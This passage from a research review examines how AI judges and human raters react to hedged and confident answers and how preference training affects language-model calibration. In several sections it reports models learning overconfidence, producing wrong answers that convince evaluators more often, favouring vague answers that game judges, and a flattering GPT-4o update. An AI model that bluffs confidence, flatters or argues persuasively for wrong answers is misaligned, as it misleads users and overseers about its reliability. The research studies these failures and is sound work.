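| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Adding a certainty marker such as "definitely" to the incorrect response made it less persuasive to all five judges, so a developer who worried only about such markers would miss most of the problem.

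GPT-4o lost only 5 points when comparing two answers, far fewer than when it marked single answers. A judge choosing between two answers can discount a hedge if the other answer is clearly wrong, but tone influences the verdict more when the answers are closer in quality. The researchers had Llama-3-70B compare a stronger and a weaker GPT model on prompts where both, one or neither might be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the time when neither used markers, but only 22.8% when its answers contained hedges. A leaderboard built on the latter verdicts would rank the weaker model higher because of the hedges.

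The researchers tried warning judges that the markers might be deceptive and asking them to reason step by step. Both methods reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Newer judges

The judges in EMBER date from 2024, and tone affects more recent ones much less. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They hedged the correct answers with phrases such as "It is possible that" and made the incorrect ones sound certain with phrases such as "It is definitively established that".

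Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and the open model gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Yin and colleagues give no results for the same pairs without the change of tone, so some of the errors may have had other causes. Even if tone caused all of Claude's errors, it affected only five of 500 verdicts.

Warning the judges about confident phrasing raised gpt-oss-120b to 96.0% and Gemma to 96.4%. Asking them to review their first verdict for this bias had nearly the same effect.

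Invented citations misled the judges more than a confident tone did. When the incorrect answer cited a made-up study or institution, Claude's accuracy was 78.8%, gpt-oss-120b's was 71.2%, and Gemma's was 51.0%, which is about chance. An assistant trained on these judges' verdicts would be rewarded more for appearing well sourced than for sounding confident.

These results come from questions with clear and widely published answers, which strong judges can often check from memory, so they don't show how the same judges would treat a hedged forecast about interest rates. Checking also doesn't always protect a judge from someone else's confidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a false reviewer's note swayed a judge with access to the evidence more when it used the word "definitely" than when it used "might".

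The penalty can also be larger where there is no single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), all seven models tested scored hedged answers to job interview questions lower than confident ones. The gap ranged from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave hedged answers an average of 2.44 and confident ones 3.74. But an employer might reasonably value confidence in an interview, and some of the paired answers differed in more than tone. One hedged answer said that Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows, "mainly" concerns the worst case, while the confident version left out that word.

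### Where machines go further than people

Both the early reward model and the EMBER judges ranked plain, certain and hedged texts in the same order as people had in the preference datasets. The human raters didn't favor certainty markers, and the models don't seem to have learned to favor them either.

The penalty for hedging appears much larger under Llama-3-70B than in the human preference datasets. In those datasets, the 9-point gap between plain and hedged texts corresponds to a difference of about 0.18 in Bradley-Terry reward. The fall from 58.6% to 22.8% under Llama-3-70B corresponds to about 1.57, nearly nine times as much. The comparison is rough, because a hedge in the human data might concern a minor detail of a long text, while the researchers deliberately added hedges to the AI answers. A fair test would have people and models judge the same pairs.

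The first part of EMBER tests people and AI judges on the same kind of answers, and the contrast between them is clearer there. People who were given the correct answers could ignore the tone of a response, but several of the 2024 AI judges could not.

These tests leave out the kind of uncertainty that people liked best, which is a probability for the event itself, such as "There is an 80% chance that the bank will hold its rate." Fein and colleagues and EMBER used phrases such as "I'm not sure", which also did badly with Gaertig and Simmons's participants. Leng and colleagues used numbers, but only for the assistant's confidence in its answer. None of them tested whether a grader would prefer the 80% forecast to a flat prediction, as people probably would. If graders penalize such forecasts too, they would train assistants to avoid something that raters appreciate.

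*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges favoured vague answers more than people did when comparing pairs in which one answer had an added flaw. A vague answer differs from a hedged one because it can sound certain while making no claim that anyone could check. An assistant trained on these judges' preferences could learn to give vague answers, avoiding both the penalty for admitting doubt and the risk of being wrong.

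## What this does to the calibration of trained models

Training can amplify a small bias in raters. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that make the same claim, one plainly and one with a hedge, and pick the plain one 54% of the time. This is close to the gap Zhou and colleagues found in the preference datasets. In the Bradley-Terry model, the plain answer's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 54/46, or about 0.16. The optimal assistant multiplies the odds of a plain answer by exp(0.16 / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β at 0.05, that is about 25, so an assistant that began by hedging half its answers would end up hedging about 4% of them.

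The same multiplier applies to direct preference optimization. Leng and colleagues explain that this method defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

The harm this does depends on which answers were hedged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the assistant's answers are right, and it initially hedges 30% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

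| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that carry a hedge | 30% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that carry a hedge | 70% | 9% |
| Hedged answers that are right | 30% | 17% |
| Plain answers that are right | 70% | 52% |

Hedges become rarer but more reliable as warnings. The accuracy of unhedged answers falls from 70% to about 50%.

The example assumes that the reward model learns the 54–46 preference exactly and applies it equally to right and wrong answers. It also assumes that training does not change the claims themselves and that it reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates. A reward model that exaggerates the raters' preference would strengthen the effect.

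### Three kinds of calibration

When asked for the capital of Mauritania, an assistant might answer "Nouakchott" in 60% of repeated attempts (its internal probability), say it is 90% confident (its stated confidence), and write "It's Nouakchott" without a hedge (its wording). Any of these can be well calibrated while the others aren't. Raters see the wording and sometimes a stated number, but never the internal probability, so any preference for confident-sounding answers can't directly affect it.

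Most studies report the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose an assistant claims 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 45 right, and claims 60% on another 40 and gets 24 right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, and their weighted average is 9 points.

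A well-calibrated assistant's confidence can still fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so studies often also measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

### Internal probabilities

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare the probability GPT-4 gave each answer choice on multiple-choice exam questions with how often that choice was right. The two matched closely in the base model, but much less closely after post-training, the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, since both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show which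 stage worsened calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to open questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on models from four families, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

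To narrow down the cause, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, fine-tuned the same way and then trained with direct preference optimization, was significantly worse calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how each training stage scores the model. Suppose a model gives the same answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by giving that answer less often, and training on text prediction rewards this correction because the loss is a proper scoring rule. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense only when no such correction would help. Preference training does not similarly reward getting the proportions right.

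Preference training can therefore cause overconfidence even if raters care only about correctness. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the assistant gives its usual answer 70% of the time. That answer is right on 70% of questions, and raters can recognize the right answer 60% of the time. The usual answer then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, of comparisons. If the reward model can't distinguish the questions where the usual answer is wrong, it learns the same 54–46 preference for that answer on every question. With β at 0.05, the trained assistant gives its usual answer 98% of the time, although that answer is still right on only 70% of questions.

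However, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models of every size they compared. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Their internal measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. They also asked the models to reason briefly before answering, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning worsens the calibration of base models on mathematics. When a base model reasons through the same problem many times, its most common answer is nearly always right, but many attempts reach other answers, so the model looks underconfident.

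At least some of the lost calibration is recoverable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that corrections improved calibration in two models trained with direct preference optimization. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pre-trained model as a reference to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which cut its calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

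### Stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested two models before and after preference training, asking each version to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

The researchers then trained assistants themselves using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training an assistant against a reward model. They also devised two fixes for the reward models' preference for high confidence scores. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model:

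1. Take existing comparisons in which one answer is clearly better, and add an instruction to state confidence.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
3. Train the existing reward model further, so that it prefers the high score on the answer raters chose and the low score on the answer they rejected.
4. Train the assistant with the corrected reward model, asking for a confidence score in some of the prompts.

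The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

1. Remove the confidence score from the assistant's answer and have the reward model score what is left.
2. Compare the result with a running average of recent rewards.
3. Raise the reward if the answer beat the average and the assistant was confident, or if it fell short and the assistant was unsure. Lower it in the other two cases.

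The formula is

final reward = R + 2 × (R − average) × (c − 0.5)

where R is the reward without the confidence score and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 1.5 earns 1.9 when the assistant states 0.9 and 1.2 when it states 0.2. An answer with a reward of 0.5 earns 0.1 and 0.8 respectively.

These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

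| Questions | Before PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with confidence prompts, old reward model | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
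| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Leng and colleagues' Llama results don't fit their description of standard PPO as making calibration worse. Including the tests in which the model reasoned first, standard PPO lowered Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy often rose, which shrinks the error even if the model's confidence stays the same. On school mathematics with reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 99% both before and after PPO.

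The middle column is better evidence that a reward model's bias can reach the assistant. Under standard PPO, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to reward. In the middle column, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, so the old reward model's bias could affect the rewards. By the same calculation, the assistant's average confidence on the misconception questions was about 99%, compared with 89% under standard PPO. PPO-M used the same kind of prompts with a corrected reward model, and its error on these questions was 15 points lower.

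The fixes had little effect on quality. Llama's accuracy in these tests stayed within about 2.5 points of its accuracy with standard PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, standard PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, standard PPO got 14.6, PPO-M 14.1 and PPO-C 13.7.

They are also only partial fixes. With PPO-C, Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions fell to 4.6 points, but a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one only 58% of the time, the same as under standard PPO. The model's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its confidence in a given answer was not a much better guide to whether that answer was right.

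The design of the fixes may be part of the reason. PPO-M treats the rater's choice as correct, so a wrong answer that impressed a rater trains the reward model to favour high confidence. PPO-C's reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. An assistant that expected its answer to be even slightly better than average would get the most reward by claiming complete certainty.

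### Hedges and certainty markers

The evidence on wording comes mainly from older models. Zhou and colleagues compared a base GPT-3 model with one trained on example answers and one trained on preferences, and Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. The base models and the GPT-3 model trained on examples used more hedges than certainty markers, while the preference-trained models did the opposite.

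This seems to conflict with the preference data, where raters slightly favoured plain texts over those with certainty markers, but most of the prompts in this test asked the models to say how sure they were, which discouraged plain answers. Raters preferred certainty markers to hedges by about 54 to 46. Training on such preferences could therefore favour certainty markers when an assistant has to say something about its confidence, and plain statements when it doesn't. When they weren't asked how sure they were, the nine assistants in the main study used any marker in only about 5% of their answers.

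The comparison between training stages counts phrases but doesn't measure whether the hedges fell on the wrong answers. It shows that the tone changed, but not that calibration got worse, because the earlier model could have hedged too much.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

An assistant can also mislead people about its reliability through its arguments. Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions that their model got wrong both before and after preference training. They trained the model for the reading task twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

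| Task | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer testing the programs. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

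Critics who examined the code argue that the set-up made this result likely. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The assistant received only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. The critics checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, which classified nearly nine in ten as lacking enough information to settle the question.

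The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving it and the assistant the full passages. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. The assistant's accuracy rose above 70%, but had stayed around chance in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts also affected the results. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming task.

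The original experimenters replied that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software.

Both sides can be right, because preference training made wrong answers more persuasive when graders couldn't check them and, in the one setting the critics repeated, made answers more accurate when graders could check them. How much the original result matters in practice depends on how often real graders lack the information they need. A rater judging a forecast of next month's interest rates always lacks it, but nobody has shown that the result applies to forecasts.

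### What else could make assistants overconfident

Some of the overconfidence is there before preference training starts. By the earlier calculation, the Llama model in Leng and colleagues' experiments had an average stated confidence of about 93% on the common-sense questions before PPO, when its accuracy was 72%. This may come from the example answers it was trained on. People who write such answers can look up what they don't know, so a model that imitates them may learn to sound sure about facts it hasn't learned.

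Refusal training can shift calibration in either direction. OpenAI notes that preference training can leave a model refusing harmless requests or hedging too much. Refusals can also make an assistant look better calibrated without changing how it expresses confidence. Suppose it claims 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, a gap of 30 points. If it learns to decline 30 of them, including only 5 it would have got right, its accuracy on the other 70 is 79% and the gap falls to 11 points.

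Calibration also depends on the format of the answer. Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a sentence, but less well calibrated when they reasoned first. A benchmark that accepts only a letter doesn't let a model hedge, and right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

Two of the experiments above help separate these causes. The Mistral comparison suggests that preference training damaged internal probabilities more than imitating example answers did, though it can't show whether the raters' tastes were responsible. The Llama experiment with confidence prompts shows that a biased reward model can raise stated confidence.

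A similar test for wording would train two copies of one assistant on the same comparisons, except that in one set the hedged and plain versions of a claim would win equally often. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping some labels as a possible remedy, but warn that it could introduce new biases.

### Newer models

Assistants that reason before answering seem to be better calibrated. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models had lower calibration error on average, and reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated. The largest Qwen3 model gave more reliable confidence estimates than GPT-4.1, which was more accurate but poorly calibrated.

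The wording of the answers was more informative than the stated percentages or the token probabilities. The researchers measured it by having another language model judge how uncertain each answer sounded.

But the same hedge can signal different levels of confidence on different sets of questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, such as "I think", they measured how often a model's other attempts at the same question agreed with the sentence containing it. They then used the average for that phrase to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points within the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were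 off by 8 and 12 points.

The models also drew few distinctions between one hedge and another. Most ranked phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user of that model can learn something from whether it hedges, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether preference training caused the problem.

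A newer model does not necessarily admit ignorance more often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were wrong at least as often as they were right, so Mythos 5 lost nothing on balance by declining to give them.

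## Feedback from repeated interaction

A one-shot rater can't tell how often an assistant is right when it says it is certain, but someone who uses the assistant every day might find out. If its certain answers keep turning out wrong, the user can start to give them less weight, and false confidence will no longer increase the user's trust. This works only if the user remembers earlier answers, discovers which ones were wrong, and is free to ignore the assistant or switch to another.

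When those conditions hold, a confident error should lower a user's trust more than a confident right answer raises it. As an invented example, suppose a new user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be reliable, with 95% of its confident answers right, or a bluffer, with 60% right. A bluffer makes confident errors eight times as often, so one such error cuts the chance that the assistant is reliable from 50% to 11%. A right answer raises it only from 50% to 61%, because even a bluffer is usually right. It would take five right answers in a row to undo one error. If the user finds out whether an answer was right only one time in ten, these changes in trust take about ten times as long.

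### When advisers' errors come to light

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who named a ten-pound range and said how confident they were in it. Confidence averaged 95% for the confident advisers and 30% for the cautious ones. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after submitting a final estimate. The accurate advisers were right about all five, and the inaccurate ones were wrong about all five. A second study, with 377 people, repeated the test and added groups who didn't automatically learn the true weights.

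These are the advisers' average credibility ratings among participants who did learn them (higher is better):

| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Accurate and cautious | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Inaccurate and cautious | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence helped accurate advisers slightly, though the benefit wasn't statistically significant in the second study, and it hurt inaccurate ones more. In the first study, however, an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved their estimates. They moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's. Seeing the advisers' errors removed the advantage of sounding sure, but participants didn't follow an overconfident adviser any less than a cautious one who was just as wrong.

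When people don't learn the outcomes, confidence is as persuasive over repeated interactions as it is in a single encounter. Participants in the second study who never learned the true weights moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards that of cautious ones, whether or not the adviser was accurate.

Before each photograph, participants in a third group could spend one lottery ticket on feedback about their adviser, when a perfect estimate earned only two. Among those with a cautious adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Participants who never bought feedback moved their estimates 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's and 42% of the way towards a cautious adviser's. Those who did buy it moved 67% and 68% of the way, respectively. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback,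 the buyers may have differed from the others in more than what they learned.

Participants were less interested in checking a confident adviser, which partly kept them from discovering overconfidence. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which assumes that the visibility of errors is fixed. An assistant that sounds certain may likewise keep its users from looking up the answers that would reveal its errors.

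Even showing people the outcomes doesn't always help. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident financial adviser after following 24 stock forecasts. Sah and colleagues point out that both advisers in that study called the same 18 stocks correctly, and that the overconfident one made the same calls with about 15 percentage points more confidence. The overconfident forecast was therefore closer to what happened on 18 stocks and further away on six. A student who counted which adviser was closer on each stock would prefer the overconfident one by 18 to 6. People would notice that this adviser can still have the worse Brier score only if they remembered how badly the forecasts missed as well as how often. The students had little reason to keep such a record, since they made no estimates of their own and apparently had no money at stake.

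### Confidence that nobody can hold against you

People also forgive some displays of confidence more easily than others. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task of reading emotions from faces. The partner's score would affect their chance of winning $50. Half the participants read the candidates' written predictions of how they had done in a practice round. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident candidate sprawled across neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one was hunched and quiet. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

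| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| By posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

A second run with 201 people and a different task gave nearly the same result. The confident candidate's share fell to 36% when they expressed confidence in words and stayed at 66% when they expressed it through posture and voice.

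Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by plausible deniability. A candidate who predicts an excellent score can be proved wrong by the actual score, but one who shows confidence only through posture, such as leaning back in a chair, has made no prediction to check. In a later experiment, they found that confident body language backfired when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Their account also reconciles two earlier groups of studies. Eyewitnesses who said they were certain and were wrong lost credibility, while members of work groups who merely acted confident kept their status after their poor scores were revealed.

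An assistant has no posture, but it can convey confidence through a plain statement, without saying how certain it is. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, people relied on plain replies nearly as often as on replies with certainty markers. If users also forgive a wrong plain statement more readily than a wrong "I'm certain", repeated interaction would discourage certainty markers without encouraging hedges. The one-shot preference data seem to favour the same outcome. The experiments on job partners don't settle whether users are more forgiving of plain statements, because a plain statement about a capital city is still a claim that the user can check.

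### Games with a fallible AI

Zhou and colleagues also tested repeated interaction directly in a version of their trivia experiment. Participants played 50 rounds with an AI agent called Marvin. Each round showed them a question about an obscure capital city and Marvin's answer, which included a certainty marker or a hedge. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, and then got feedback on the decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on him would end with zero points.

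Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each of three settings:

- In the calibrated setting, right answers carried certainty markers and wrong ones carried hedges throughout.
- In the overconfident setting, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds carried certainty markers.
- In the underconfident setting, five right answers in the first 20 rounds carried hedges.

The last 30 rounds were calibrated in all three settings. Players in the calibrated setting learned quickly and made the right decision 97% of the time overall. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with certainty markers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

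Early overconfidence did lasting damage to players' decisions, but early underconfidence did not. When Marvin started out underconfident, players made the right decision 66% of the time during the miscalibrated rounds and 98% of the time afterwards. When Marvin started out overconfident, they went from 76% to only 86%, or about four wrong decisions in the last 30 rounds, compared with fewer than one for the underconfident group.

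Players didn't immediately stop relying on falsely confident answers. In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident setting, they relied on 81% of the answers with certainty markers, although only 66% of those answers were right. Relying on them was still sensible, because about ten were right and five were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would have gained five points. A player who reacted to the errors by distrusting every certain answer would have missed those points, and more in the later rounds.

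The errors also affected how players read hedges. Every hedged answer in the overconfident setting was wrong, yet players relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in a control condition. Once "I'm certain" had misled them, players seem to have trusted Marvin's other signals less. This matters for restoring trust in an assistant with a reputation for bluffing, because users may no longer treat its honest hedges as warnings.

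The samples were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some participants who were confused by the confident errors, in which case the remaining scores understate the harm those errors did.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, ran a similar game with confidence given as numbers instead of phrases. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions were invented, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

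The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The researchers call this calibrated, but by the usual definition the AI was underconfident, because its average confidence was only about 57%. Players could learn that high confidence meant a right answer. After ten rounds, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then the normal pattern resumed.

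| Confident errors | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Winnings from round 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | $1.18 |

Each group had 27 to 39 people, so the smaller differences may be noise, and the drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. Late in the game, players who had seen five confident errors could again use the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as players who had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less.

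The distrust also spread to other subjects. In another version, the confident errors were only in trivia or only in mathematics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. People seem to judge a source partly as a whole, which increases the penalty for bluffing on any subject.

The two games gave different results on underconfidence. Among Dhuliawala and colleagues' players, five right answers with low confidence reduced later winnings from 5.2 to 4.2 cents a round, nearly as much as five confident errors, which reduced them to 4.0. The results may differ because a person can go back to accepting an assistant's answers and still be slow to bet much on them. Zhou and colleagues' players only chose whether to rely on Marvin, while Dhuliawala and colleagues' players also chose how much to bet.

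In both games, players became warier of a source that had been confidently wrong, which supports the hypothesis. But the repeated interactions all took place in one sitting. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average, and players learned the outcomes within seconds. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might dampen the effect. Someone who asks an assistant about interest rates in March and learns the answer in April may not remember how confident the assistant sounded.

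### Familiarity without outcomes

Using the same source many times is not the same as learning how often it was right. Without outcomes, people can still compare its answers with their own opinions. For a question with two possible answers, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the rate at which a person and an independent adviser will agree:

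agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a is the chance that the person is right and b is the chance that the adviser is right. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Agreement therefore carries information about accuracy, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

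How well agreement indicates an adviser's accuracy depends on what the person already knows. Someone who is guessing agrees with each adviser half the time and learns nothing about either. Someone with a misconception, who is right only 30% of the time, agrees with the better adviser on 38% of questions and with the worse one on 46%. Judging by agreement, that person would trust the worse adviser. Agreement works worst as a substitute for feedback on subjects people know little about, and people often ask an assistant about such subjects.

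Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea by having people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. In the first experiment, the advice was independent of the participant's own judgement. Participants gave higher competence ratings to advisers who were more accurate and whose confidence matched their accuracy. These effects didn't differ significantly between participants who heard a tone after each wrong decision and those who got no feedback. But each group had only 23 people, and in the group without feedback the effects on ratings weren't statistically significant on their own.

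The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. Advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and agreed with the participant's first answer either 80% or 60% of the time. Participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed more often as more competent, but did not rate the more accurate advisers higher. The more accurate advisers did have slightly more influence on participants' final answers. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still raised an adviser's rating.

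Repeated interaction affects the content of an assistant's answers as well as their tone. A user who expects the central bank to hold its rate will trust an assistant less for forecasting a cut, just as a one-shot rater would, and the assistant can regain that trust only if the user learns that the bank did cut. A user who never checks the outcome will come to prefer an assistant that repeats the common view, or the user's own view if that differs.

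Seeing the correct answers matters even more when people can choose their advisers. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments in which people got to know two advisers and then picked one for each new question. Some questions were about the dates of 20th-century events. In one pairing, an accurate adviser was about four years off on average, while an agreeing adviser stayed close to the participant's own guess and was about 16 years off. Participants who had been shown the correct dates chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had not. Individuals in the latter group ranged from always choosing the accurate adviser to always choosing the agreeing one.

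So even without seeing outcomes, people didn't favor agreement over accuracy, which is better than the competence ratings would suggest. But when both advisers were similarly accurate, people who didn't see outcomes chose, 63% of the time, the one who agreed with them more. For people who saw outcomes, the figure was 52%, though the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

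OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Many of these users could have known the assistant well from regular use, but they had little information about how its answers turned out, and the updated model was more flattering. Experience with the assistant helps only if users have discovered its earlier mistakes and take them into account when rating. We can't tell from one update how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and the episode is better evidence about whether ratings reward agreement than about whether they reward stated certainty.

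### From wary users to better training

A user's distrust changes a source only if the source responds to it, and human advisers don't always respond. *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) reports that advisers stayed overconfident even when the people they advised punished them for it. Theory doesn't predict full honesty either. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that experts whose audience sees both the report and the outcome can credibly convey only part of what they know, much like the reputation-minded forecasters described earlier.

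Concern for credibility can also make a source hold back. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied a joint venture in which a leader with private information advised followers on whether to invest. Investing often suited the leader better than the followers. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes held back from recommending investments that might have been profitable. The equivalent for an assistant would be to hedge or decline whenever an error might be remembered, even on questions it would probably get right.

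An assistant's developer has to turn users' experience into a training signal, because the assistant doesn't choose how to protect its reputation in this way. The developer could, for example, collect ratings of whole conversations, ask users for a rating some days later, or record whether they come back.

Rating a whole conversation adds information only if an error surfaces before the conversation ends. For example, a programmer might run the assistant's code and report that it crashes. But if someone asks ten questions about next month's interest rates, they still rate the conversation before anyone knows whether the answers were right.

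Outcomes affect whether users return only to the extent that users discover them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bluffing assistant gives each user four confident wrong answers a week, and 25% of users who discover at least one of them leave. A hedging assistant flags its doubtful answers, so no users leave over errors, but 10% leave because of the hedges.

| Chance that a user discovers a given error | Bluffing assistant's users who stay | Hedging assistant's users who stay |
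|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 77% | 90% |

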